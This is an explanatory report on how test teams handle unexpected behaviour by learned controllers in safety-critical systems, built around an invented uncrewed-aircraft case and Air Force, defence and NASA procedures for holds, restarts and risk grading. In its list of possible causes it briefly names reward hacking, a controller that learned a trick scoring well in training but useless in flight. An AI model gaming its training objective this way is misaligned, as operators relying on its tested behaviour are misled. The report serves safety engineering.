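# Handling unexpected learned behaviour found in pre-deployment testing of safety-critical systems

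## Unexpected behaviour in learned systems and the decisions it forces

A learned system's decisions come at least partly from a model that learned from data or by trial and error, rather than only from hand-written rules. Engineers put such models into aircraft, road vehicles, weapons and other safety-critical systems, whose malfunction can kill or injure people or destroy property. Before releasing a system for use, they do pre-deployment testing, usually in simulation and then in the real world under controlled conditions. Sometimes the system does something in those tests that nobody on the team foresaw. If it crashes, the team knows it has a problem. Deciding whether to carry on is harder when the system does something odd but breaks no limit and finishes its job, because the team has no broken rule to point to.

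More testing makes unexpected behaviour rarer in use but cannot eliminate it. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, say the normal sequence of diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests cannot cover every situation in which an autonomous system might have to make a decision. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the number of possible combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and other conditions easily in the billions to trillions.

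The terms used here come from system safety, the branch of engineering that finds and controls dangers. A hazard is a condition that can lead to injury, damage or loss. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through chance or because a last safeguard held. Risk combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability. The US military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, rates severity and probability on separate scales, which is useful because multiplying them can hide important differences. A fault that destroys a $10 million aircraft once in 1,000 flights and one that does $10,000 of damage on every flight both cost an average of $10,000 a flight, but no reasonable programme would treat them alike. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all planned safeguards are in place, and someone has to accept it. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference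 page on the standard, lists artificial intelligence and autonomy among the sources of hazard that a safety assessment must cover.

When testing reveals unexpected behaviour, its severity is easier to estimate than its probability. The team can estimate severity by asking what the same behaviour would have done in a more dangerous situation. But it has only a single event from which to estimate probability, and usually no theory of what caused it.

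### An invented case

In an invented example, an uncrewed aircraft flies under a learned controller, a model that turns sensor readings into commands for the engine and control surfaces. The test team flies the same task 300 times with the same hardware, software and trained model. In 299 runs the aircraft flies much as it did in simulation. In the remaining run it makes an abrupt climbing turn that no simulation predicted, then completes the task. The aircraft stays within every safety limit, so the run-time monitor, a separate mechanism that takes control from the learned controller when the aircraft reaches a set limit, does not intervene.

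That run passes a checklist of requirements, but two competent engineers could still interpret it in opposite ways. One might suppose that the aircraft avoided something real that the simulator did not contain, such as a bird, while the other might suppose that the controller has a fault that will recur, next time close to a hillside. It is also unclear whether the turn was a near miss, because that depends on why the airspace above the aircraft was empty. If the range staff had cleared it as a planned precaution, nothing came close to going wrong, but if it just happened to be empty, the safe outcome was due to chance.

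### What makes behaviour unexpected

Behaviour is unexpected when it departs from what the team predicted before the test, whether or not it does harm or breaks a requirement. A failure occurs when the system does not do its job, and a requirement violation occurs when a result falls outside a written limit. The climbing turn was unexpected, but it was neither a failure nor a violation.

A system can also cause harm without behaving unexpectedly. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) discussed two incidents in which a Tesla on its semi-autonomous "autopilot" drove into a stationary fire engine at 60 mph. The designers had made the system ignore radar returns from stationary objects because so many were false alarms, and had left the driver to deal with real obstacles. Before the official investigations had finished, Sparrow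 and colleagues thought the cars had probably behaved as intended. Unexpected behaviour can also be welcome. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs from a description somewhat surprised its developers.

Emergent behaviour arises from the interaction of a system's parts, without anyone having explicitly programmed it. Both Defense Department guidebooks add that it is hard to predict from the behaviour of the components. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems gives the example of two people on a delayed phone line who keep talking over each other and then fall silent together. Neither person intends the pattern and neither telephone contains it, but anyone who has used such a line expects it. Emergent behaviour is therefore not always a surprise, though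 people often use the term that way. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", a phrase that would be redundant if all emergent behaviour were unanticipated. Some unexpected behaviour is also not emergent, as when a single image classifier mislabels a single picture.

Behaviour is therefore surprising only relative to a prediction. Sparrow and colleagues start diagnosing any shortfall by asking whether the system performed as expected, which nobody can answer without a prior expectation. If people keep that expectation only in their heads, it tends to shift once they have seen the result, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. An engineer who learns that the wind was gusting during the odd run can easily persuade herself that she would have expected a sharp response to a gust. A written, dated prediction at least establishes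 what the team believed beforehand.

The prediction has to be specific to be useful. For the aircraft, the team might predict that the bank angle will stay below 20 degrees on the straight part of the route, in winds up to a stated speed, for a named version of the trained model. The team has to judge how wide to make the range, since nobody will investigate the climbing turn if the range is wide enough to include it, and people will stop investigating altogether if the range is so narrow that every flight falls outside it. The team also cannot list every quantity in advance and may leave out the one that matters. A partial remedy is to save the simulated runs as a baseline and flag any recorded quantity that falls outside their spread.

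When a team does not know what the right behaviour would be, it can still predict how the behaviour should change when an input changes. Metamorphic testing, which the Department of Defense recommends for some learned systems, relies on such predictions. The tester alters an input in a way that should have a known effect, or none, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. For example, even if nobody knows the ideal path for an aircraft in a given wind, repainting a hangar beside the route should not alter the path the system chooses. If it does, the team has found unexpected behaviour.

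### Why the cause is hard to find

In conventional software, an engineer can in principle trace an error back to the instruction that produced it. For a tester, even a program that counts as artificial intelligence is "just software" if people wrote its rules, according to the guidebook on AI-enabled systems. In machine learning, developers give a model many examples, or let it try actions and score the results, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. A computer vision model may hold hundreds of millions of these numbers, which generally have no straightforward meaning individually, so there is no line of code to which an engineer can trace an error. The difference is partly one of degree, since the Department of Defense concedes in its guidebook on autonomous systems that large hand-written programs can also be nearly impossible to analyse completely.

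A learned system can go wrong even when nobody made a mistake in the code. Sparrow and colleagues describe an image classifier whose training pictures of cats showed only house cats and tigers. It will probably do badly on cougars. If its users need it to recognise cougars, the problem is a gap in the training examples rather than a design error or a programming bug, and inspecting the program would not reveal it.

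The same researchers divide a machine's decision-making into perception, reasoning and the selection of an action. Applied to the invented aircraft, the division shows how many explanations fit a single turn:

- The perception stage may have registered a glint of sunlight as an obstacle.
- Perception may have registered a real bird correctly, while the reasoning stage wrongly extrapolated its path across the aircraft's own.
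- Both may have worked, and the selection stage may have picked a violent manoeuvre where a gentle one would have served.
- The controller may have learned a trick that scored well in training and is useless in the air, which engineers call reward hacking.

Each explanation calls for a different repair, but they all look the same from the ground. To tell them apart, the team needs a record of the controller's internal states during the run, so the recording equipment must be installed beforehand. Even a full record needs interpretation, because the controller's internal representation of the world will not resemble a person's. Some learned controllers also have no clear boundary between the stages, as Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge. Engineers have tools that estimate which inputs most influenced an output, for example by making many small changes to the input and measuring how the output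 changes. These estimates can suggest a cause but seldom prove it.

Repeating the run may not help either. Small changes in input can sharply change a learned model's output, which engineers call brittleness. The Department of Defense notes that testers may therefore be unable to reproduce a test, because they cannot recreate the exact input that reached the model. The next day, the sun may be slightly lower or a sensor half a degree warmer. If the aircraft does not repeat its turn, the team cannot tell whether the cause is gone or the conditions were different.

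Brittleness also makes test results a less reliable guide to behaviour in untested conditions. An ordinary aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly across most of its operating range, and engineers can use physics to anticipate exceptions, such as those near the speed of sound. For most learned models, no theory identifies such places in advance, and bad behaviour can appear intermittently in the middle of the range instead of clustering at the edges. Standard methods of test design sample some conditions and assume smooth behaviour in between. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems cautions that these methods tend to overestimate how predictable a learned system is, and it recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, often by different techniques. It also warns that a model can pass a small set of tests by luck, without making its decisions for the right reasons. Completing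 the task is therefore weak evidence that the reasons behind the climbing turn were sound.

Chance also affects training. Developers commonly start a model from random numbers and show it the examples in random order, and a model that learns by trial and error tries some of its actions at random. Two training runs with the same code and data can therefore produce models that score alike on average but behave differently in rare situations. A test result thus applies only to the system under test, the exact version that the team tested. A second controller from the same process might never make the turn, or might make it more often. If a fleet uses identical copies of one controller, however, a quirk found in one aircraft is probably present in all of them. Sparrow and colleagues point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same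 moment.

Retraining the controller with examples that discourage the turn is the obvious repair, but it adjusts the same numbers that govern everything else the controller does. The Department of Defense states that a model's performance changes every time developers retrain it on new data, and that nobody can generally predict whether the change will be small or large. Retraining might remove the turn but make the landings worse. Engineers guard against this with regression testing, repeating earlier tests after a change to see whether old abilities survive. With a brittle model, they also have to look for new worst cases, since a stable average can hide them.

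Some systems keep learning while in use, so test results describe their behaviour only at the time of the test, even if no one repairs them afterwards. The guidebook on autonomous systems describes a hypothetical vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. Its operators might barely notice the change until the terrain turned brown.

### The four decisions

When an odd trace appears on the screen while the aircraft is in the air, the team therefore has no quick way to learn the cause, but it still has to make four decisions.

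The team first has to decide whether to stop or continue, often within seconds. A hold suspends some or all tests until a named person authorises their resumption. It uses range time and money and may cause a missed deadline, but the team can lift it later, which is a reason to stop when continuing risks a crash. However, testing is partly meant to produce surprises. Sparrow and colleagues expect the development of advanced autonomous systems that work alongside people to need far more experiment and discovery than a traditional programme, and a team that grounded its aircraft for every oddity would learn very little. A hold can also be partial, so that the team continues only in simulation, or flies only where an identical turn could hurt nobody. An organisation can write rules about stopping before the first flight, which leaves the team less to decide on the spot. Some organisations already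 have written rules for test safety in general. The Air Force Test Center (2022), for example, makes compliance with its policy on test safety reviews mandatory.

To classify the event, the team decides whether the climbing turn was a hazard, a near miss, a harmless quirk or a sensible response to something the simulator lacked. The label usually determines how much attention the event gets afterwards. Staying within every limit does not show that the turn was harmless, because the people who set those limits had not imagined it. Calling it a hazard is also hard to support, because the team cannot yet name a condition under which the turn would lead to harm. The accurate label may be "cause unknown", which many forms do not include as an option.

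The team has to decide what to preserve and whom to tell. Sensor data, internal logs, the trained model, the written prediction and a record of the weather all matter, and some of these are easily lost. A developer who overwrites the trained model with a new version that evening destroys the best evidence. Escalation brings in people with more authority or less stake in the schedule. If the team tells nobody else, only people who want the tests to finish will know of a reason to delay them.

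Resuming flights requires a person with the authority to approve it and a statement of the evidence that person needs first. One could require a proven cause, though one may never be found for a learned controller. One could accept a repaired controller, which is a new system with a shorter test record than the old one. Or one could fly the same controller with stronger safeguards, such as more height or a tighter run-time monitor, and accept the residual risk with the cause still unknown. In the invented case, the aircraft has landed, the other 299 runs appear normal, and the next flight is scheduled, but nobody has chosen among these options.

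## The flight-test rule for stopping, reporting and restarting a test

If the climbing turn had happened on a US Air Force range, the team would already have had a written procedure to follow. The Air Force Test Center sets it out in Instruction 91-202. Most of the instruction concerns planning and approval, and only a page or two covers unexpected events. Paragraphs 7.4 and 7.5 deal with what happens on the day of the test, and 8.1 and 8.2 with changes to a plan that a commander has already approved. The November 2022 edition replaced one from 2018 and was still current in February 2025, when the *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) listed it as a reference. The handbook gathers the rules and good practice that apply at Edwards Air Force Base in California, which is home to one of the center's two test wings and where Demsher is a test safety engineer.

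Before an Air Force test begins, the team writes a test plan and a safety plan, and independent reviewers go through the safety plan. The test execution authority, the government official who accepts the remaining risk, then signs the package. The Center calls the signed package a contract between the team and the official, which helps explain why a surprise matters even if nothing breaks. The official accepted the risks of the test as the team described it, and a surprise is a sign that the description was wrong somewhere.

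### What counts as an unexpected test event

The Center defines an unexpected test event as one that affects the continued safe execution of the test. It gives six examples and adds that there may be others:

- unexpected or unplanned damage to the system under test or its support equipment
- a breach of a safety-of-test limit
- an "unfavorable" departure from what simulation or analysis predicted
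- a hazard that occurs with a frequency the team did not anticipate
- a planned safeguard that fails and so lets a hazard occur
- a hazard whose cause the team has not fully identified or understood

This is narrower than unexpected behaviour in general, because the event has to relate to safety. A controller that unexpectedly saved fuel would not qualify.

Demsher adds two boundary cases. A reading that passes a limit only because someone entered the wrong calibration equation into the recording equipment does not count, though the team should consider noting it as a lesson. A malfunction that affects safety counts even if it occurs in equipment fitted only for the test. Demsher's example is the unexpected opening of a spin chute, a parachute that pulls an aircraft out of a spin.

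Applying the calibration exception to a learned controller takes care, because it matters where the bad reading went. If it went only to a screen on the ground, it didn't affect the aircraft. But if it also went into the controller, the aircraft flew on false information, and the team has learned how the model responds to it.

### From the hold to the restart

The team puts the test on hold when an unexpected test event occurs or when it suspects one. It needs no permission and does not have to establish what happened first. Any discussion of whether the event was serious takes place while the test is stopped.

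The team then consults an independent test safety officer, who helps test projects follow the safety policy and has no stake in this one. The officer decides whether to confirm the event. The Air Force Test Center gives no criteria for this decision beyond the definition and the six examples, and sets no deadline.

It is not quite clear what happens to the hold if the safety officer does not confirm an event. Paragraph 8.2 reserves the restart for the test execution authority or someone higher whenever a test has been "suspended for safety", and a hold on mere suspicion might fit that phrase. But Demsher lists the requirement under the actions for confirmed events, so at Edwards a restart after an unconfirmed suspicion apparently does not need a commander's signature. That seems the more sensible reading, because a team with a deadline would have a strong reason not to voice suspicions if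 every one went to a commander. Raising a doubt may then require only a conversation with the safety officer, but the officer's answer largely determines whether a commander has to decide about the restart.

Under paragraph 7.5, if a hazard occurred but the event does not qualify as an unexpected test event, the team still reports it to the test safety office as soon as practical, for instance after the debrief. Demsher has the Edwards teams record it as a lesson learned and describe it again when they close the test. Neither paragraph requires the team to report an oddity that is neither an unexpected test event nor a hazard. Demsher encourages, but does not require, teams to enter suspected events in the wing's online tracker, which would capture some of these oddities.

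Under the parent instruction, the independent officer confirms the event and then reports it up the chain of command. The 412th Test Wing's supplement (2023) instead assigns the reporting to the project safety lead, who is the main author of the safety plan, or to the test unit's own safety officer. That person must notify the members of the safety review board, the wing's test safety office and the test execution authority. More people hear about the event this way, but they hear from someone inside the unit that wants to finish the test. This is less of a concern because the independent officer already knows about the event and could correct a flattering account. The wing also requires an entry in the tracker within one working day of the confirmation.

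Testers divide a programme into test points, each a planned measurement under stated conditions. Points associated with the event stay on hold, but unrelated ones can go ahead if the team and the independent officer both agree. The officer may bring in other reviewers to help decide which points are associated with the event.

To get the held points back, the team writes an amendment to the safety plan. In it, the team describes the event, summarises its understanding of the cause "by either analysis or hypothesis", and explains how it intends to resume. Allowing a hypothesis is important for learned systems, because a team that had to prove the cause might never fly again. The Center does not say how good the hypothesis has to be.

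Under paragraph 8.1, changes to an approved plan are normal, and unexpected results are one reasonable ground for them. Under paragraph 8.2, every unexpected test event counts as a major change, which requires new safety planning, an independent review and the test execution authority's approval before the affected testing continues. The reviewers must include at least the chair of the safety review board and an operations reviewer with experience of running similar tests. The Center wants the same people who reviewed the original plan, if they are available. They will know the plan best, but they also failed to foresee the event, and some may prefer an explanation in which nobody could have foreseen it.

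In the last step, the test execution authority signs. The Center does not treat silence as approval, so a team that has sent in its amendment cannot fly just because it has heard no objection.

### Who signs, and who counts as independent

Riskier tests need approval from a more senior official. Reviewers place each hazard on a grid of severity against probability, then give the whole test a risk rating at least as high as that of its worst hazard. A squadron commander can approve a low-risk test. Medium-risk tests need approval from the group commander, one level up, and high-risk tests from the commander of the Air Force Test Center, who may delegate this authority in writing to a wing commander. Demsher reports that the Center's commander did so in an August 2024 memorandum, and that the wing commanders may not delegate the authority to their deputies.

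If a surprise raises the risk level, approval moves to the official for the higher level. If the team thinks the risk has fallen, it still needs approval from the official for the old level, so it cannot get an easier approval by rating its own test as safer.

Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026) sets out very similar levels of authority for hazards in the systems and facilities that the complex operates, from the squadron commander or director up to the complex's commander. The complex belongs to the same Test Center, so the similarity doesn't show how a civil or foreign test organisation would divide the authority.

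The Center defines an independent reviewer as someone who has no vested interest in the test's success and was not directly responsible for writing the test package. A person has a vested interest if the test's outcome can be expected to directly affect their finances, professional standing or reputation. Including standing and reputation is sensible, because an engineer on a government salary may have no financial stake in a controller but have spent three years working on it.

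In practice the boundary is less strict than this sounds. The Center prefers reviewers from outside the test unit, especially for tests that the team rates as medium or high risk, but it allows reviewers from within. Demsher explains that neither helping to develop the safety plan nor taking part in the test disqualifies someone by itself. The handbook does advise against reviewers from the prime contractor, because their employer has a financial interest in the result. A reviewer from the next office who answers to the same squadron commander would often qualify, even though disappointing that commander could indirectly hurt the reviewer's career.

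The rules for the board's chair are stricter. The chair has to be a government employee outside the control or influence of the organisation running the test, and has to have direct access to the commander.

None of this applies to the person who authorises the restart. The test execution authority has to be in the chain of command of the organisation that conducts the test, so for a low-risk test it is normally the commander of the squadron flying it. The Center plainly intends this. It separates the people who judge the risk from the person who accepts it, and it tries to stop that person from pressuring the reviewers. Commanders who expect to sign should stay away from the board's formal meeting, because their presence might influence it. If the reviewers disagree, the chair decides and records the disagreement, and the dissenters should write a comment for the commander to read before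 signing.

A commander who overrules a written objection will have to explain that decision if the aircraft crashes, which is a deterrent. But it works only if a reviewer objects. If the reviewers accept a poorly supported hypothesis, the decision rests with a commander who is under pressure to keep the squadron on schedule.

### Tests in a hurry

According to Demsher, the wing commander at Edwards can designate an urgent test as accelerated or as part of a surge, which gives it priority over other programmes. The test must still meet every documentation and review requirement, but it moves faster because the steps happen closer together. Typically, a single meeting covers both the technical review and the safety review, and the approving official is then briefed and can sign on the spot.

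The Air Force Test Center describes the combined meeting as an option for urgent tests and for tests that are lower in risk, less complex or easy to understand. This is a drawback for learned systems, because a test of a new learned controller could qualify on urgency alone. The board's chair has the final say on the type of review and could refuse, but would have to do so just after the wing commander had declared the programme urgent.

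Demsher makes no exception for accelerated tests in the procedure for unexpected events. On paper, a team in a surge must therefore stop on suspicion and wait for the same signature as any other team. But a handbook can't ensure that people under pressure are as ready to suspect something as they would otherwise be, because that depends on their judgement.

### The climbing turn under the rule

Would the team in the invented case have to stop flying after the climbing turn?

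Most of the six examples do not obviously fit the turn. It did no damage and broke no limit. The run-time monitor did not intervene, but the team had designed it to act only at the limits, so no planned safeguard failed. The frequency of a hazard can be unanticipated only if the team had listed the hazard and formed some expectation about it, and nobody had listed this turn as one. The turn departed from prediction, but not clearly in an unfavourable way. The remaining example is a hazard whose cause the team does not fully understand. Nobody understands the cause of the turn, so this example fits if the turn was a hazard.

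The better reading of the rule is that the team holds the test and calls the safety officer. The list is open-ended, the underlying criterion is whether the event affects safe execution, and suspecting that it does is enough. The team has reason to suspect this because it cannot rule out the same turn happening next to a hillside. A team that wanted to carry on could still argue from this list that it had no event to report. That would be a poor argument, but the text does not rule it out.

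If the officer confirms the event, the next argument is about which test points are unrelated to it. On an ordinary aircraft this is often easy to settle, because a fault in the landing gear has little to do with a radio test. Here one trained model flies every part of every route, and nobody knows what set off the turn, so it is hard to call any flight under that controller unrelated. The team could still run simulations, test the radios on the ground, or fly the same airframe on a conventional autopilot. The team should plan its schedule for a much larger interruption than the phrase "associated test points" suggests.

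The team must then give a cause in the amendment, by analysis or hypothesis. It has at least two hypotheses, a real bird and a fault in the controller. An honest team would state both and describe what it would expect to see in later flights under each, but the instruction doesn't prevent it from stating only the bird hypothesis.

Who has to sign depends on the chance of losing the aircraft, which nobody knows. Suppose the aircraft costs $1 million and flies where it cannot hurt anyone. The Center classes the loss of a smaller uncrewed aircraft by its cost, not automatically as catastrophic, and $1 million falls one severity class below that. Suppose also that, before the turn, the board had put the chance of losing the aircraft during the approved period of testing below 0.1%. The grid then gives low risk, which requires a squadron commander's signature. But the Center's probability table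 lists a mishap that almost happened during similar testing as an example of a chance between 1% and 10%. If the board calls the turn a near miss and follows that example, the test becomes high risk, and the decision goes to the wing commander or the commander of the Center. A compromise estimate between 0.1% and 1% would send it to the group commander.

The rank of the officer who signs may therefore depend on why the airspace above the aircraft was empty. If the range staff had cleared it, the squadron commander may be able to sign, but if it was empty by luck, a general might have to decide. This makes some sense, since luck is a bad safeguard. But the board is putting one strange event into a percentage band, and the Center concedes that it is hard to compute numerical probabilities with confidence for new and unproven systems. Its instruction also covers the case in which reviewers lack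 the information to assess the risk, which may be the most accurate finding for a turn with no known cause. The test safety office then works out a course of action and may reconvene the reviewers later.

The rule allows each of the team's options for restarting, as long as the amendment describes the plan and the official accepts the risk. The Center's instruction has no provision specific to learned systems, so it leaves open whether repairing the controller by retraining it creates a new system under test. A careful chair would say that a retrained controller is a new system.

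Arnold Engineering Development Complex has a rule that would be useful if the team flies the same controller with a person as the extra safeguard. Arnold puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1. When a hazard analysis there relies on a human action as one of its main safeguards, the analyst may not rate the mishap as less likely than level C, even if the calculated probability is lower. On the Test Center's grid, level C would keep the hypothetical aircraft at medium risk. A board that adopted this limit could not send the decision back to the squadron commander just because a ground operator had promised to watch closely and take over in time.

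### Two problems with the wording

The word "unfavorable" suits the quantities that flight testers usually predict, because everyone can tell which direction is bad. Flutter, for example, is a vibration that can draw energy from the passing air until it breaks a wing. Engineers predict how quickly the vibration should die away at each speed, then fly a little faster each time. They stop if it dies away more slowly than predicted, but if it dies away faster, they have more margin than they thought.

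A flight path chosen by a learned controller has no such direction. Climbing might be safer or more dangerous than holding course, depending on what is overhead, and the team cannot tell whether the surprise was good or bad without knowing why it happened. Under time pressure, people are likely to judge it by the outcome, which was fine. Even with flutter, a better-than-predicted result deserves more suspicion than the rule's wording suggests, because the prediction for the next speed will come from the same faulty model.

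Deleting the adjective would make every flight end in a hold, because no flight matches its prediction exactly. A more practical fix would be to treat any result outside the range the team predicted in writing, in either direction, as a suspected event. The officer could then quickly dismiss the harmless ones. The Air Force Test Center already tells planners to define when they will stop, and it suggests a more gradual build-up when predictions are doubtful. Neither requires a team to stop for an unexpected result that looks good.

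The example about causes has the opposite fault, because with a learned system it may cover nearly everything. Suppose the safety plan lists drifting off the runway centreline as a hazard, with an expected frequency of about one landing in fifty and a wide runway as the safeguard. On the fortieth landing the aircraft drifts, which is close to the expected frequency, and the runway is wide enough. But nobody can explain why the model drifted on this landing and not on the one before, so on a literal reading the cause is not fully understood and the aircraft stays on the ground until a commander signs.

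The Center can hardly have meant that, since it has a separate paragraph for hazards that occur without being unexpected test events, and on the literal reading a learned system would almost never produce such a hazard. Teams that applied the rule literally would face a hold every few days and would probably start to treat the signature as a formality. More likely, teams would loosen what they count as understanding an event. They might accept "The network generalised poorly to low sun" as a cause, even if it only describes the landing that went wrong and does not help anyone predict which landings will go wrong next.

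The safety plan could state in advance that a cause counts as understood when the team can reproduce the behaviour on demand in simulation, or can name the conditions that trigger it and show that it does not occur without them. This standard requires less than a full account of the model's internal workings, and a learned system can sometimes meet it. A brittle system often will not, and the event then remains recorded as unexplained. How to record and grade such an event is a separate problem, but Arnold's engineers are at least not allowed to omit a hazard from an analysis just because they cannot quantify it.

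The breadth of this example partly makes up for the narrowness of "unfavorable". The Center's glossary counts potential conditions as hazards, as well as real ones. A controller liable to make sudden turns for no known reason is arguably such a condition, even if this turn was harmless. Read that way, the rule covers the climbing turn. But someone on the team has to be willing to read it that way after the aircraft has returned undamaged and done what it was supposed to do.

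### Whether teams follow the rule, and whether it works

A written rule is evidence of what an organisation wants its people to do, but not of how often they do it. The Air Force Test Center's safety office assesses compliance during visits and remotely, and the 412th Test Wing reviews the safety programme of each of its test units. But the Center's instruction contains no figures on how many events have been suspected by teams or confirmed by officers, or on how long the holds lasted.

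A count of entries in the Edwards tracker would be of limited use, because a unit with no entries may have had no surprises, or may have had several and suspected none of them. A better check would be for someone outside the unit to use the flight recordings to find every flight that strayed well beyond its prediction, then calculate what share of them led to a hold. That would measure compliance, at least for surprises that show up in the data.

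It is harder to find out whether the rule prevents accidents. Crashes in testing are rare, so a programme could ignore the rule for years without a crash. When a hold prevents one, the only visible result is usually a delay. Comparing accident rates before and after the rule took effect would also provide little evidence, because the aircraft, tasks and people changed over the same years.

The Center requires each wing to keep a searchable archive of lessons learned, and asks that the archive include the value the safety review process added. It suggests that the test team and the test safety office supply those entries, though both took part in the process they would be assessing.

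## Classifying and recording behaviour whose cause is unknown

Once a test is on hold, somebody has to record what happened and decide how serious it is. Engineers usually do this with a grading scheme, a set of fixed categories that lets a manager compare a cracked bracket with a software error and deal with the worse one first. Such schemes work best for faults whose cause is eventually found. Engineers may never find the cause of the climbing turn in the invented case, so it matters how they would grade an unexplained event under each scheme.

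### Grading by harm and likelihood

US defence programmes grade hazards with the scales in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. This section uses the 2012 scales, though the current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), includes a first set of changes. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, Critical if the loss could reach $1 million, Marginal if it could reach $100,000, and Negligible below that. Injury and environmental damage have separate thresholds.

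Probability runs from Frequent through Probable, Occasional and Remote to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A further level, Eliminated, is only for hazards that no longer exist, and it cannot be assigned on the basis of training, warnings or protective equipment. A grid assigns a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low to each combination of severity and probability.

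The scheme grades hazards, and the climbing turn was an event, so the team first has to name a hazard, such as "controller makes abrupt manoeuvres for no known reason". One of the standard's optional tasks adds a space in the hazard log for the causal factor. The team can write "unknown" there, but this doesn't affect the risk level. A leaking valve that engineers fully understand gets the same risk level as an unexplained turn if both have the same severity and estimated probability.

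For that estimate, the Department of Defense prefers measured frequencies but lets teams use verbal descriptions when they have no data. With one event and no known cause, choosing between "likely to occur sometime" and "unlikely, but possible" in the life of an aircraft is close to guessing.

For software, the Department of Defense accepts that severity and probability are not enough. It considers the failure probability of a single software function difficult to determine at best, and past data no help. Engineers therefore pair severity with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. There are five categories:

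- Autonomous: the software controls hazardous equipment, and nothing else can reliably detect a problem and step in.
- Semi-autonomous: an independent safety mechanism has time to step in.
- Redundant fault tolerant: something else must complete each command, and there are several independent safeguards.
- Influential: the software only informs a person, who doesn't need to act on it to avoid a mishap.
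- No safety impact.

Severity and control together give a criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines how much analysis and testing the software needs. At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. If any of that work is missing, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then either pays for the work or prepares a formal acceptance of a High risk.

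This is a better way to treat ignorance, because anything the team has not examined counts against the system. But the index tracks missing work, and a team can finish every task without understanding why the system made the turn. Code analysis suits a learned controller especially badly, and a reviewer who took the task literally would still mark it complete, even though the reason for the turn lies in the trained parameters and not in the code.

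Devoid and Middendorf, safety engineers at the consultancy A-P-T Research, argue in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* that the traditional rating doesn't work at all for learned components, because the chance of a misclassification is hard to determine and a misclassification is itself a source of hazard that may make another hazard more severe. They would instead examine the training and test data, the model, the system's operating conditions, and the model's influence on safety-critical functions. They accept that a measured success rate can sometimes stand in for a probability, but warn that a slight change in operating conditions can change that rate a lot. Their criticism is sound, but the case for their remedy is weaker, since they developed it at their own firm and give no example of a fault that it caught and an ordinary review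 missed.

Civil aviation also sorts problems mainly by effect. The US Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 20-189 covers problem reports still open when a manufacturer seeks approval for a system. A report is classed as "significant" if the problem could lead to a failure condition rated major or worse, or could affect compliance with the operating rules. It is "functional" if the problem has a less serious effect on what the system does, "process" if the problem is a lapse in the development process that cannot affect safety or function, and "life-cycle data" if the problem is a deficiency in the development records.

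None of these classes is specifically for unknown causes. But the significant and functional classes both include potential effects, so an engineer who cannot rule out a second turn close to a hillside has good reason to choose "significant". Classifying the turn as a process problem would be hard to defend, because that requires confidence that the problem can't affect safety.

### Grading by how much the team knows

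NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds robotic spacecraft, has a scheme that gives ignorance a scale of its own. In NASA's *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports*, engineers give each problem two numbers. One rates the effect from 1 (negligible) through 2 (significant) to 3 (major). The other rates what they know about the cause and the fix:

| Rating | Cause | Fix | Could it happen again? |
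|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known | Certain | No |
| 2 | Unknown | Certain | No |
| 3 | Known | Uncertain | Possibly |
| 4 | Unknown | Uncertain | Possibly |

A report with an effect rating of 2 or 3 and a cause-and-fix rating of 3 or 4 gets a "red flag". Someone must attach a statement that describes the symptom, cause, effect, possible impact on the mission and corrective action, and explains the reasons for accepting the residual risk. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center has the same rule, and NASA's *Problem/Failure Reporting Procedures* require the project manager's signature there.

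JPL applies the red flag to closed reports. A project can therefore close a report on a problem it never explained, as long as it records that the problem is unexplained and why it accepted the risk. This is probably the scheme's most useful feature for learned systems, because a team that must name a cause before closing a report will tend to name one even without good evidence.

Rating 2 is the weak point, because it requires certainty about a fix for a cause that nobody knows. This is possible with hardware, for example when engineers replace a valve that sticks for no known reason with a design that has no moving parts. But the rating is also an easy way to avoid the red flag. Goddard's wording for rating 2 is more careful than JPL's, since it leaves some possibility that the problem will recur. JPL has a partial safeguard under NASA's *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval*,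 which has the project's system engineering organisation review every system-related report with an unknown cause, with or without a red flag.

JPL's engineers rate the effect as if the system had no backup. This rule suits learned systems well. McCormick, Graydon and colleagues point out in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty* that redundant computers can fail together if they all run the same faulty software. Two copies of one trained controller can fail together in the same way, and under the JPL rule the second copy cannot lower the rating.

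Viking, Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Seasat were among the programmes that certified they used JPL's independent review. This is good evidence that large projects can work with the review, but much weaker evidence that it prevents failures. Seasat lost power little more than three months after launch, and Galileo's main antenna never opened properly. Nobody knows how these spacecraft would have fared without the review.

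The JPL scheme also starts only when someone files a problem report. The climbing turn broke no requirement, so an engineer could reasonably think there was no problem to report. Even after an investigation, the team may doubt that anything happened. A September 2025 handbook from NASA's Goddard center lists "sufficient uncertainty" that the event occurred as one possible outcome. That outcome would suit a turn that appeared only on one faulty tracking radar, but not the climbing turn, which the aircraft's own instruments recorded.

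In the car industry, the international standard ISO 21448 covers dangers caused by the limitations of a vehicle's intended functions rather than by broken parts. It classifies driving scenarios separately by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups, partly by searching for scenarios that nobody has thought of.

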